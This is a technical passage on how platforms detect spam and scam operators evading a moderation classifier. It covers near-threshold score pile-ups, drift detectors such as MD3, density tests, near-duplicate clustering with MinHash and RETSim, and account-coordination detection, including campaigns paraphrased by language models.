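The size of the edits affects how close the first version to pass comes to the threshold. If a scam starts at 0.95 and each edit lowers its score by 0.05, that version scores 0.75. If the operator instead makes one edit that lowers the score by 0.25, it scores 0.70.

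Researchers study this behaviour as strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a favourable decision from a classifier. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, set out the standard model. A person with features *x* knows the classifier exactly and picks new features *x*′ to maximise

γ × *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)

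where *f*(*x*′) is 1 if the decision is favourable and 0 if not, γ is what a favourable decision is worth, and *c* is the cost of the change, which grows with its size. Suppose a scam post is worth $100 to its operator if it stays up, and lowering its score by 0.01 costs $6 in lost persuasiveness. Moving a post from 0.95 to just below 0.80 costs about $90 and leaves a profit of $10. Going on to 0.70 would cost $150, and rewriting a post that starts at 0.99 would cost at least $114, so a rational operator does neither.

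In this model, everyone either moves exactly to the boundary or stays put. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, unless nobody moves, the resulting distribution must have a break, with an empty stretch on the side people have left. On a platform, that would mean a spike of posts just under 0.80 and a gap just above it.

Jagadeesan and colleagues criticise the model mainly because real data seldom look so neat. American credit scores from 2003 showed no break at 620, a common cutoff for the best loans. Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to buy fake reviews, yet the ratings show no significant break at the rounding points. In a field experiment in Kenya, an app rewarded participants if it classified them as having high incomes. Participants who saw the app's formula mostly changed their behaviour in the right direction, but by very different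 amounts, and those who did not see it often moved in the wrong direction. The exception is New York's high-school exit exams, where scores did show breaks because teachers lifted them to just above the pass mark while grading. The breaks disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012.

Spammers fall somewhere between the students and the teachers. They can't see scores, as the teachers could, but they can retry easily and copy whatever works. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a situation closer to theirs, in which manipulation has a fixed cost and changes the score by a random amount. If a rewrite lowers a score of 0.95 by anything from 0 to 0.40 with equal probability, 62.5% of rewrites pass. The passing rewrites are spread evenly from 0.55 to 0.80, so four-fifths of them are in the band. This overfills the band without producing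 a spike at the edge, so counting scores over a fairly wide range is safer than looking for a spike.

### When no pile-up forms

Some disguises lower a post's score far below the threshold in one step. If the operators move their sales pitch from the text into an image that the classifier doesn't read, the posts may score 0.05. Another 2,000 posts at that score make no visible difference among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. The band count stays at 4,000, while recall falls as much as before.

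Operators may also disguise their posts more than they need to. Someone with a copy of the classifier can see how far below the threshold each version scores, and someone whose posts keep being removed within hours, after users report them, may assume that a lighter disguise is too risky. Language models make this more likely because they can rewrite a message many times with almost no effort, and the argument that operators will stop early assumes that changes take effort. An unchanged number of posts just below the threshold is therefore weak evidence that nobody is evading the classifier.

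### Counting the band

The wave raises the band's daily count from 4,000 to 6,000. How unusual that is depends on how much the count varies on ordinary days. If posts arrived independently, the count would follow a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √4,000, or about 63, and 2,000 extra posts would be about 32 standard deviations above normal. If the platform's records show a standard deviation of 400, the same increase is only 5 standard deviations.

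Like the number of reports, the band's count varies more than it would by chance alone, because posts can arrive in bursts, such as when an angry argument fills the band with borderline insults. If all the posts in the band came in independent bursts of 40, the count would have a standard deviation of 400.

The choice of standard deviation matters because it sets the alarm level, even though an excess of 5 standard deviations is still easy to detect. In the table, the alarm is three standard deviations above 4,000, and the true variation is assumed to follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 400 in both rows.

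| Standard deviation used | Alarm at | False alarms on ordinary days | Chance of noticing 2,000 extra posts in a day | Chance of noticing 500 extra posts in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 (Poisson) | 4,190 | 32% | nearly 100% | 78% |
| 400 (observed) | 5,200 | 0.1% | 98% | 4% |

The Poisson alarm would go off falsely on about one ordinary day in three, and the team would soon stop investigating it. An alarm set from the observed variation would be usable but would miss small waves on any single day. A CUSUM with the settings used earlier for known-bad sources would recover some of the lost sensitivity, detecting 500 extra posts a day (1.25 standard deviations) in about a week.

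The same method works on hourly counts. If these vary independently, a daily standard deviation of 400 corresponds to about 82 an hour, and the wave adds 83 posts an hour. A CUSUM would then detect the wave in about 10 hours, the same time as the test on known-bad sources, but without requiring a list of sources. However, part of the variation usually affects a whole day at once, as when a news story keeps people arguing until evening, and an hourly CUSUM could accumulate that day's excess and raise a false alarm.

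General growth in traffic also adds posts to the band. If the platform gets 10% more posts of every kind, the band gains 400, so the band's share of all posts is a better measure than its count. In the wave, that share rises from 0.4% to 0.6%. More abuse with unchanged recall also adds posts to the band, but it raises the number at or above 0.80 too. In the wave, that number falls from 9,000 to 7,000 while the band gains 2,000, and few harmless changes would lower one count and raise the other by the same amount.

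A platform with several thresholds needs to measure a band of scores just below each one. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) report in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* that in the summer of 2022, Facebook's classifier for violent and inciting comments had one threshold for hiding a comment and a higher one for deleting it. Readers see a hidden comment only if they change the default display setting. A spammer who needs an audience gains little by avoiding deletion if the comment is still hidden, so a pile-up would more likely form below the threshold for hiding.

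### Margin density drift detection

Sethi and Kantardzic turned the idea into a general method, margin density drift detection (MD3), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*. A classifier's margin is the region around its decision boundary where its predictions are uncertain, and the margin density is the share of items that fall there. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest gap it can find, so its training procedure defines the margin. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, an item is in the margin if the probabilities of the two classes differ by no more than a chosen width. The default width of 0.5 covers scores from 0.25 to 0.75.

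The method tracks the margin density with an EWMA, the same kind of running average as in the score tests. Each item counts as 1 if it is in the margin and 0 if not, and the newest has a weight of 1 ÷ *N*, so *N* sets roughly how many recent items matter. The method also splits the training data into parts, trains on all but one, measures the margin density on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The mean and standard deviation of these densities serve as the reference. An alarm goes off when the running average differs from that mean by more than Θ standard deviations (the researchers used Θ = 2). People then label the next *N* items, and the method retrains the classifier only if its accuracy on them has dropped by more than Θ standard deviations.

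The method depends on a second cause of pile-ups, unrelated to effort. A classifier that spreads its weight over many features gives an in-between score to an item that has lost some suspicious features but kept others. The researchers built a simulation with 15 useful features and changed them one at a time. Margin density jumped at the sixth change, giving a warning one change before errors appeared. The method worked poorly with a classifier that relied on only a few features, and with that classifier it raised no alarm on data about phishing sites.

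The researchers also tested MD3 on four security datasets whose contents changed over time. The table gives the classifier's accuracy over each stream with the support vector machine version of MD3.

| Dataset | Never retrained | MD3 | Every item labelled | Share labelled under MD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email | 57.5% | 87.3% | 90.6% | 18.9% |
| SpamAssassin email | 67.0% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 12.6% |
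| Phishing sites | 86.9% | 91.7% | 92.9% | 5.3% |
| Network intrusions | 79.6% | 89.4% | 90.1% | 7.9% |

MD3 raised two false alarms across the four streams, compared with seven for a method that tracks the items' features without using the classifier. The researchers also scrambled the least informative quarter of the features in six ordinary datasets. MD3 raised no alarms, while the feature-tracking method raised at least one false alarm on each dataset.

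These are good results for a method that needs labels only after an alarm. However, nobody knew exactly what had changed in the security datasets or when, and no attacker was responding to the classifier under test. MD3 also missed a change in a simulated dataset that was so large that items crossed the boundary without stopping in the margin. The error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the margin density barely changed. The researchers considered such drastic shifts rare in practice, but a determined attacker may produce one on purpose. The researchers' later design adds a hidden detector.

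To use MD3, the invented platform should count only posts scoring from 0.60 to 0.80, because MD3's margin covers both sides of the boundary and evasion fills only the lower side. The alarm should also require a rise in the band's share, since MD3 reacts to falls as well. The experiments used values of *N* from 150 to 2,500, which are too small for a band that holds 0.4% of posts. With *N* at 2,500, chance alone gives the running average a standard deviation of about 0.0009, so the wave's rise of 0.002 would barely pass an alarm set at two standard deviations. With *N* at 50,000, or 72 minutes of traffic, the standard deviation from chance falls to 0.0002, and the ordinary variation of 10% in the band's share matters more.

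The accuracy check also needs replacing, because the wave lowers accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.7%. The wave is much easier to detect by labeling a random sample of posts from inside the band. If 500 of the band's usual 4,000 posts are violating, a sample of 100 would contain about 12 violations on an ordinary day and 42 during the wave.

The width of the band is worth testing. On the phishing data, MD3 failed with a width of 0.05 because too few items fell inside the band, but it worked with every larger width the researchers tried. They recommend 0.25 to 0.75. The platform would make the equivalent mistake if it used a band from 0.78 to 0.80, which would miss the wave's posts at 0.70.

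### A patented version

US patent 11551137, *Machine learning adversarial campaign mitigation on a computing device* (2023), applies similar reasoning mainly to malware detectors. It distinguishes difficult inputs, which naturally confuse a classifier, from adversarial ones, which someone has designed to fool it. Both kinds concentrate near the decision boundary, so a single uncertain score doesn't prove an attack. The monitor therefore looks for a campaign, meaning scores that fall close to the boundary at "higher-than-historical rates" over some period. The patent's example is a run of 10,000 detections, all with uncertain scores. Such a run would not occur on the invented platform, where only 6,000 of a million posts are in the band even during the wave, so only the comparison with past rates is useful there.

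The patent also describes an automatic response. The defender simulates several attacks in advance and works out for each how often malicious and clean items receive each score. When an attack begins, the device replaces each score with

*p*<sub>malicious</sub>(score) ÷ [*p*<sub>clean</sub>(score) + *p*<sub>malicious</sub>(score)]

and reverses decisions in the score ranges where that helps. It returns to the original classifier once the attack has ended.

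The formula treats malicious and clean items as equally common, which would be a serious mistake on a social platform. During the wave, the band contains 2,500 of the 10,000 violating posts, or 25%, and 3,500 of the 990,000 innocent ones, or 0.35%. The formula gives a post in the band a 98.6% chance of being a violation, but the true share is 2,500 of 6,000, or 42%. A platform that relied on the formula and removed the whole band would take down 3,500 innocent posts a day. The patent lets the defender choose the cutoff for the new score, which could limit the harm, but choosing it sensibly would require weighting the two groups by their real sizes.

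As evidence, the patent is thin. It gives no width for the interval, no alarm level and no test results.

### The economists' density test

Economists have a test for pile-ups that needs no historical data. To study a programme with a cutoff, such as a scholarship for everyone who scores above 70, they often compare people who barely qualified with people who barely missed out. The comparison is fair only if people couldn't choose their side of the cutoff, so in 2008 Justin McCrary proposed checking whether the number of people at each score jumps at the cutoff.

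Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, begin with a simple test of whether tossing a fair coin could have produced the split between cases just below and just above the cutoff. In Turkish municipal elections, the largest Islamic party lost by up to two percentage points in 47 places and won by up to two points in 53. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 62% of the time, so the result gives no sign of manipulation.

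The formal version allows for a density that slopes. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2019), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, plot the share of cases at or below each score, fit a smooth curve to that plot on each side of the cutoff, and read off the slope of each curve at the cutoff. The slope is the density there. The test statistic is

*T* = (density just above − density just below) ÷ standard error

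A value of *T* beyond ±1.96 indicates a jump at the 5% significance level. The test uses the data to set how far from the cutoff the curves extend, and corrects for the error that smoothing introduces. The researchers tried it on Head Start, an American preschool programme that in 1965 helped the 300 poorest counties apply for money. With the same smoothing range on both sides, *T* was −0.5, far from significant. Officials had calculated the poverty index from the 1960 census, so counties had no chance to manipulate it.

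A platform could apply the same test at 0.80, but the test detects a jump in density exactly at the cutoff. The invented wave makes a hump around 0.70 and can leave the density smooth at 0.80, so the test would probably miss it.

Classifier scores also break the assumptions of the standard test, which needs a continuous score on which no single value is especially common. Many classifiers give most posts a score close to 0 or 1, so the density can rise steeply near a high threshold such as 0.95, and a coin-toss comparison would show an imbalance even without manipulation. Calibration can cause a worse problem because some methods assign one calibrated score to a whole range of raw scores, which might put hundreds of posts at exactly 0.79 and none between 0.79 and 0.82. Running the test on the raw scores, with the threshold converted to match, avoids these artificial steps. Another check is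 to run the test at cutoffs where the platform does nothing, such as 0.70 and 0.90. If there are jumps there too, a jump at 0.80 is weak evidence of manipulation.

Failed attempts at evasion can hide the gap that successful evasion leaves just above the threshold. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) describes a teacher who raises failing pupils' scores exactly to the pass mark. This leaves a bunch of scores at the mark and a notch below it, where those pupils used to be. If the teacher's control is imprecise, the bunch disappears but the notch remains. Resits have a similar effect even without cheating, because only pupils who failed take the exam again, and their new scores replace the old ones. A platform's log instead keeps every attempt, so each version that the classifier removes adds a post above the threshold, which can fill the notch.

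Suppose 200 posts a day normally score from 0.78 to 0.80 and another 200 from 0.80 to 0.82. An operator adds 100 posts just below the 0.80 threshold. The split is now 300 to 200, which is 4.5 standard deviations from even, so the coin-toss test detects it easily. If the operator also made 100 failed attempts that scored just above 0.80, the split is 300 to 300 and the test detects nothing. Ishihara and Sawada prove that a smooth density rules out harmful manipulation only under certain conditions, chiefly that manipulation goes in one direction.

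Comparing the band with its own history is safer for daily monitoring. It detects that both ranges in the example have grown by half, and the reference window also contains the natural bunching and calibration steps. The density test is more useful when the reference window already includes a pile-up that has existed for years. The band count will never reveal that pile-up, but a single day's scores may show a jump at the threshold. The test is worth running before accepting a period as attack-free.

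### Moving the threshold

If operators are aiming just below the threshold, the pile-up should move when the threshold does. Suppose the platform lowers the threshold to 0.60 and the scammers notice that their posts no longer survive. They rewrite the posts again, the 0.60 to 0.80 range falls back from 6,000 posts to about 4,000, and an excess of about 2,000 appears below 0.60. If the excess came from a new joke to which the classifier gives slightly high scores, the people posting it are less likely to respond, and most of the excess will stay where it was. A shift that follows the threshold is the strongest evidence scores alone can provide, since it shows people responding to the platform's rule.

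On the figures above, the lower threshold would also remove 3,500 innocent posts a day across the platform. Raising the threshold instead would spare those posts but expose users to more abuse. It is also a weaker test, because an operator whose disguise already works may not bother to undo it. The team can limit the harm by lowering the threshold in only one language or one part of the product for a few days. Splitting by account is riskier, because an operator with many accounts will post from those that still work, and the excess would then vanish from the test group without reappearing at a lower score. If the platform logged earlier threshold changes, analysts can also study those without running a new test.

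Several other things can move posts at the same time:

- **Ordinary users respond too.** On Facebook, people whose comment was deleted for the first time had on average 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted over the next week, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimate. That is a large effect, because users just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23. Honest people may therefore tone down their posts after the threshold falls, which also shifts scores downwards. Hiding comments had no significant effect, so a test that hides posts would disturb ordinary users less, but operators might not notice it either.
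- **The score doesn't decide everything.** Facebook could remove a comment below the threshold after a user reported it, and other systems could spare one above it. If reviewers start working through a backlog of reports during the test, operators may change their posts for that reason.
- **Removals change how much people post.** Facebook suspended repeat offenders for a day after a deletion, which lowers counts at every score. Operators who repost removed messages have the opposite effect, and the old band may grow for a day or two before it shrinks.
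- **The classifier may change.** The platform should keep the same model version throughout the test.

The team can check most of these by comparing against a part of the product where the threshold stays the same. If the excess moves down only where the threshold was lowered, and stops just below the new threshold, ordinary caution or a change in traffic is unlikely to explain it. If the excess stays where it was, operators may not have noticed the change yet, so the team should first check that the operators have lost enough posts to care.

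## Grouping near-duplicates and judging coordination

The near-threshold band on the invented platform holds 2,000 more posts than usual. Sorting the posts into clusters, or groups of near-duplicates, helps show what the extra ones are. If most of them repeat a few messages, a single operator may have sent them all, but they could also have come from an advocacy group, a fan club or people repeating a popular joke. Finding near-duplicates is easier than finding evidence that the accounts posting them act together.

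### From overlapping words to clusters

The usual method for text begins by putting each post in lower case, stripping the punctuation and listing every run of, say, three consecutive words. "Claim your free prize at this link today" has eight words and therefore six such sequences, from "claim your free" to "this link today". The Jaccard similarity of two posts is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either:

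*J*(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

If post A is the sentence above and post B ends in "now" instead of "today", they share five of seven distinct sequences, so *J* = 0.71. If post C keeps "today" but replaces "prize" with "reward", it shares only three of nine with A, so *J* = 0.33. A word in the middle of a post belongs to three sequences, so changing it lowers *J* more than changing the last word, which belongs to only one.

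Comparing full lists of sequences is slow, so a technique called MinHash replaces each list with a short signature. A hash function gives every sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence. The computer keeps the smallest number in each post, then repeats this with other hash functions. Here are three of them applied to posts A and B:

| Sequence | In post | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
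|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim your free | A and B | 52 | 17 | 88 |
| your free prize | A and B | 31 | 64 | 45 |
| free prize at | A and B | 77 | 90 | 23 |
| prize at this | A and B | 12 | 58 | 71 |
| at this link | A and B | 85 | 36 | 60 |
| this link today | A only | 40 | 73 | 9 |
| this link now | B only | 66 | 25 | 34 |
| **Smallest in A** | | 12 | 17 | 9 |
| **Smallest in B** | | 12 | 17 | 23 |

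The signatures agree in two places out of three, so the estimated similarity is 0.67. The estimate works because each of the seven sequences is equally likely to get the smallest number. The two minimums agree when the sequence with the smallest number is one of the five shared ones, which happens with probability 5/7, the Jaccard similarity. With 128 functions instead of three, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.04.

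A million posts still make about 500 billion pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of those comparisons by splitting each signature into blocks and comparing two posts only if they match exactly in at least one block. With *b* blocks of *r* numbers each, the probability that a pair with similarity *J* gets compared is 1 − (1 − *J*^*r*)^*b*. The table shows two ways to split a signature of 128 numbers.

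| Similarity of the pair | 32 blocks of 4 | 16 blocks of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.3% | almost 0% |
| 0.33 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 0.71 | 99.99% | 67% |

Longer blocks save work but miss a third of the pairs that are as alike as A and B. These misses matter less in a large cluster, where a post needs to match only one of several hundred others to join. But if the computer joins every matching pair, a chain of small differences can put two quite different posts in one cluster.

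### Disguised text and copied images

Spammers use misspellings, invisible characters and look-alike letters from other alphabets to keep software from recognizing a familiar word sequence. *RETSim* (Zhang, Vallis and colleagues, 2023) describes a small model that Google trained to match texts despite such edits. It processes characters instead of words and turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (256 in this case) that should be similar for similar texts. The engineers trained it on texts and damaged copies, in which they had inserted, deleted or swapped letters, words and sentences, and adjusted the model until copies of the same text had similar embeddings.

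In one test of RETSim, researchers altered up to a quarter of the words, characters, sentences and paragraphs in passages from 41 languages. The closest match was the correct original 97.7% of the time with RETSim and 53.8% with MinHash. The test put MinHash at somewhat of a disadvantage because it used only ten hash functions. Its similarity estimate could therefore take only 11 values, and many candidates would tie. In another test, on near-duplicate scholarly articles, MinHash used 256 hash functions and reached 91.8% accuracy, just below RETSim's 92.6% to 92.8%.

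The most relevant test used 5,252 spam emails from 196 campaigns. A spam classifier had missed these emails, and Gmail users had reported them. RETSim scored 0.747 on the adjusted Rand index, where 0 means random grouping and 1 means perfect agreement with human reviewers. An older sentence embedding scored 0.600, and SimHash, a relative of MinHash, scored 0.571. The set contained only spam, so the result doesn't show how often RETSim would put an innocent message in a spam cluster. Google has used RETSim as its main near-duplicate detector since December 2022.

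In the researchers' test on an ordinary processor, RETSim handled 270 texts a second, 46 times slower than MinHash. At that speed, the hypothetical platform could process its million daily posts in about an hour and the 6,000 posts in the band in 22 seconds, so RETSim's speed is not a major obstacle.

For images, platforms use perceptual hashes, which change little when the picture changes little. Meta's PDQ measures an image's coarse patterns of light and dark and records 256 of them as ones or zeros, depending on whether each is above the median. Meta recommends treating two images as a match if at most 31 of the 256 bits differ, according to its documentation as quoted on the software directory pkg.go.dev. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that many ordinary edits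 change fewer than 10% of the bits, while most pairs of different images differ in more than 30%. Compressed copies usually stay within Meta's limit, but copies that have been cropped, rotated, mirrored or given a border often don't, so an image cluster may be missing some of them.

### Five clusters of 400

Suppose the scam operators post five versions of their message, each 400 times a day. Comparing every pair among the band's 6,000 posts takes only about 18 million comparisons and produces five clusters of 400 among many small ones. If an ordinary burst in the band contains about 40 posts, as in the earlier calculation, each of these clusters is ten times that size.

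An alarm for any cluster of 100 posts in the band would go off about six hours into the wave, when 500 scam posts were up. The hourly CUSUM on the band's count took about ten hours. Clustering's advantage is larger for small waves. If the operators used one version instead of five, the band would gain only 400 posts, or one standard deviation, and the daily count would have a 2% chance of raising an alarm, but the cluster would still reach 100 posts in six hours.

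Flagging clusters by size alone would also catch many innocent ones, so analysts need other features to rank them. Suppose a singer's fans all send messages on the same day urging people to enter a ticket draw, and the messages read like a prize scam and mostly score around 0.72.

| Feature | One scam cluster | Fan campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on the first day | 400 | 400 |
| Growth | About 17 an hour, day and night | 10 in the first hour, 90 in the busiest, few overnight |
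| Share in the near-threshold band | 100% | 85% |
| Versions the classifier removed | 8, all before the first survivor | None |
| Match with content removed earlier | The scam's old link | None |
| Posts from accounts less than a week old | 280 | 12 |

The share in the band is weaker evidence than it looks, because near-duplicates have nearly identical text and so get similar scores. Finding all 400 there is closer to one coincidence than to 400. The band holds about one in 280 ordinary posts (0.4%). If innocent messages score like innocent posts in general, the same fraction of them would land in the band, along with all their copies.

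A cluster with members on both sides of the threshold is more informative, provided the analyst looks at the order in which they were posted. On a real platform, an innocent message that averages 0.79 would also have some copies removed, since small differences in wording change the score, but removed and surviving copies would be mixed through the day. In the scam cluster, eight versions failed and then 400 succeeded. This order is consistent with trial and error, but it would also appear if engineers had raised the threshold or released a new model in between, so the analyst should check the log first.

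Growth can mislead because a popular joke can easily outgrow a scam. The scam's steady rate is better evidence of coordination than its speed, though an operator can vary the schedule. New accounts are also suspicious, but their absence proves little because a stolen account can be years old. The link that the platform had already removed is the strongest evidence in the table, since innocent people have little reason to spread it.

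Users and news outlets that quote a scam message in full to warn others will end up in the same cluster as the scammers. These features therefore help an analyst decide which clusters to examine first, but reviewers still have to label members of a cluster before the platform treats all of them as violating posts.

### Mass copying that breaks no rules

The largest public record of mass copying is the collection of comments that US federal agencies must invite from the public when they propose a rule. Campaign groups often give their supporters a text to send. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used MinHash to sort 10.79 million of these comments into 7.94 million clusters.

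| Comments in the cluster | Clusters | Share of clusters | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,830,939 | 98.7% | 72.6% |
| 2 to 100 | 104,211 | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 1,093 | 0.01% | 3.5% |
| More than 1,000 | 424 | 0.005% | 20.3% |

The largest cluster, from a 2017 review of national monuments, has about 98,000 copies of one comment. Judged by size and similarity, these 424 clusters look far worse than anything on the invented platform. They are also coordinated in the plain sense, because someone wrote the text and asked thousands of people to send it. But sending a form letter to the government is an ordinary way to take part in politics. A platform that treated every cluster of more than 1,000 comments as an attack would have thrown out a fifth of the comments.

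The record also contains abuse that looks similar. The 2017 proceeding on net neutrality, which is not in the table, drew about 25 million submissions. Most came from organised campaigns, and investigators later found that some submissions were automated or sent in other people's names. The text of a form letter can't show whether the person named at the bottom agreed to send it.

Spangher and colleagues warn that MinHash misses deeper paraphrasing. Some campaigns now use software that reorders sentences and swaps synonyms, so the 98.7% probably includes letters that belong together.

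News coverage can also make independent channels look coordinated. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) planted machine-written campaigns among up to 195 real channels on the messaging service Telegram, then tried to detect them. During the first two weeks of the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, a detector based on shared wording had to flag 56% of the channels that compile open-source intelligence to find 80% of the planted ones. It also flagged more than half of the Israeli channels, though there were only eight. Such a detector can flag channels because they relay the same news agencies or official statements, and its false-positive rate differs between political camps because those habits differ.

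### Evidence that accounts act together

Ordinary copying spreads unevenly, among people who use different devices and most of whom never act together again. An operator with many accounts has trouble imitating this because the accounts run from a limited number of machines and customers who pay for spam or fake followers set deadlines. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a detection system that relies on these constraints and ran at Facebook and Instagram. In one of the paper's examples, 450 accounts advertising diet pills uploaded spam photos for a week from a small set of network addresses, while 450 ordinary accounts uploaded photos at scattered times from many more addresses.

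SynchroTrap ignores what posts say. It reduces each action to an account, a time and one further item, which is either the network address the action came from or its target, such as the Page that an account likes. Two accounts' actions match if they share that item and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. The system then applies Jaccard similarity to actions instead of word sequences:

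similarity = matched actions ÷ (A's actions + B's actions − matched actions)

If two accounts each upload 20 photos in a week and 15 of them match, their similarity is 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. Two strangers who use the same café's network once would score 1 ÷ 39, or about 0.03. The system links every pair above a cut-off and treats each connected group as a cluster. It discards small clusters because Facebook's security team had found that only clusters of more than 200 accounts were almost entirely malicious.

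Requiring repeated matches protects ordinary users. A shared IP address alone is weak evidence of coordination, since some addresses each had more than 100,000 people a day logging in to Facebook. Thousands of fans may post within the same minute when a song comes out, but they are unlikely to keep acting together for the rest of the week.

In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and confirmed between 99.0% and 100% of the accounts as malicious, depending on the type of action. Facebook's other defences had not caught at least 70% of the accounts in each category. These are strong results, but nobody knows how many campaigns the system missed, and its cut-off of 200 accounts excludes smaller operations.

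SynchroTrap is also slow for an early warning. Its daily comparison took a few hours and its weekly aggregation about 15, so on the invented platform it would be more useful for confirming that the five clusters have a common operator than for discovering the clusters. It needs accounts that act repeatedly, so if the operators opened 2,000 accounts and used each one once, no pair would have a history to compare.

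Attackers can spread their actions over more addresses or more time. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many accounts can use one address without detection, but with hour-long windows over a week, their formula puts it above 10^49. In practice, the protection comes from attackers having to pay for extra machines or miss deadlines.

Facebook had already tried a narrower form of the idea. *CopyCatch* (2013) describes a system that found fraudulent Page likes using only who liked which Page and when. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a later system that computes more than 20,000 features for each account, mostly from the accounts connected to it. A spammer controls how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send, unless the friends are also fake. The researchers estimate that the system reduced the number of abusive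 accounts on Facebook by 27% beyond what other methods had achieved, and they saw no sign of attackers adapting to it. Unlike SynchroTrap, it needs labels for training, some from people and many more from simpler automated rules.

### When a language model writes every copy

Near-duplicates used to be common because writing 400 different scam messages took too long. Language models have removed that constraint. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, already an old model, rewrite copied posts from two American disinformation campaigns. Vocabulary variety rose by 44%, while similarity in meaning fell by only about 7%. Detectors of machine-written text mostly failed to flag the rewritten posts. People do no better, according to *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), which cites accuracies of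 50% to 52% and concludes that such campaigns are visible only in the aggregate.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how detectable a Telegram campaign remains when its channels imitate real ones. They planted the campaign's channels themselves, so they knew which ones belonged to it. Each copied the style of a real channel and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that promoted the campaign's invented story. The figures below give the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel above a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

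| Detector looks for | Good conditions | Result | Poor conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Channels copy and paste | 1.00 | Each channel paraphrases | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts in the same two minutes | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared wording | Paraphrases with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without names | 0.74–0.80 |
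| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One a day, vague claims | 0.87–0.94 |

A fifth detector looked for shared links and worked perfectly, but only when posts carried the campaign's link. The detector for similar meaning used a multilingual embedding, and found campaigns written half in Russian and half in English as easily as the others. Paraphrasing therefore hides a busy campaign from MinHash but not from embeddings.

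The detector's score of 0.87 overstates how well it finds quiet campaigns, which are the worrying case. When each channel posted one vague claim a day in a different imitated style, the ten channels ranked most suspicious included, on average, only 0.3 of the ten planted ones. To find eight of the ten, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels, or about 32, which is four innocent channels for every planted one it found.

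Scammers have less freedom than these political campaigns did. Antonakaki and Ioannidis say that an operator can drop the shared link without losing anything, which is true if the aim is to spread a claim. But a scam has to give its victims a website, a phone number or some other contact, such as the fake support address that the automated accounts on X recommended in many different words. Platforms can cluster posts by these contact details, whatever the wording. Operators can rotate the details, as the many websites behind the Threads spam suggest, but each replacement costs money.

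Classifier scores also help, because the invented platform can limit its search for posts with similar meaning to the near-threshold band, where far fewer innocent posts could be confused with the scam. The Telegram researchers had no scores, and in their quiet campaigns the planted posts were hard to distinguish from posts by real channels covering the same events.

Timing is becoming a less reliable sign of coordination. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that coordinated accounts now adjust their posting intervals and imitate the language of real communities. Spreading posts over six hours defeated the two-minute detector on Telegram, but it might not defeat a system like SynchroTrap, which allows longer gaps and adds up a week of joint actions from the same addresses.

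Innocent users are also starting to look more alike. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated their experiment in a simulation where language models ran every channel. Every detector failed, including the one for similar meaning, which scored between 0.57 and 0.61. Simulated channels outside any campaign resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones do, so the planted channels didn't stand out. Real platforms are far less uniform, but they will become more so as more people let a model write their posts. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) also cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the patterns of an information campaign without direct human control.

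A detector tuned on last year's traffic may therefore raise more false alarms this year even if abuse stays the same. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors on later data than they were trained on. It also recommends testing them against harmless users who post as often as bots do, because randomly chosen users are too easy to tell apart from bots. For the invented platform, that means testing the cluster alarm on fan campaigns and petitions from recent weeks that match the scam in volume and bursts.

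## Evasions that the classifier's own scores do not show

Scam posts that score as low as harmless ones do not pile up just below the threshold. Suppose a new operation joins the invented platform with fresh accounts and links and publishes 2,000 scam posts a day, all scoring 0.01. The number of posts near the threshold stays the same, and so do the scores of posts from known-bad sources. The classifier still catches 9,000 violating posts a day, but the total has risen from 10,000 to 12,000, so recall has fallen from 90% to 75%.

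If the established operation made the same change, the platform would see catches fall to 7,000, but catches would also fall if the operators had given up. User reports could still reveal either operation. To find the new operation from classifier output, the platform needs a second classifier that the operators haven't learned to fool.

### Why more unlabelled posts do not help

The 2,000 new posts could just as well be birthday greetings, in which case recall would still be 90%. The score logs would be the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can show whether recall is 90% or 75%.

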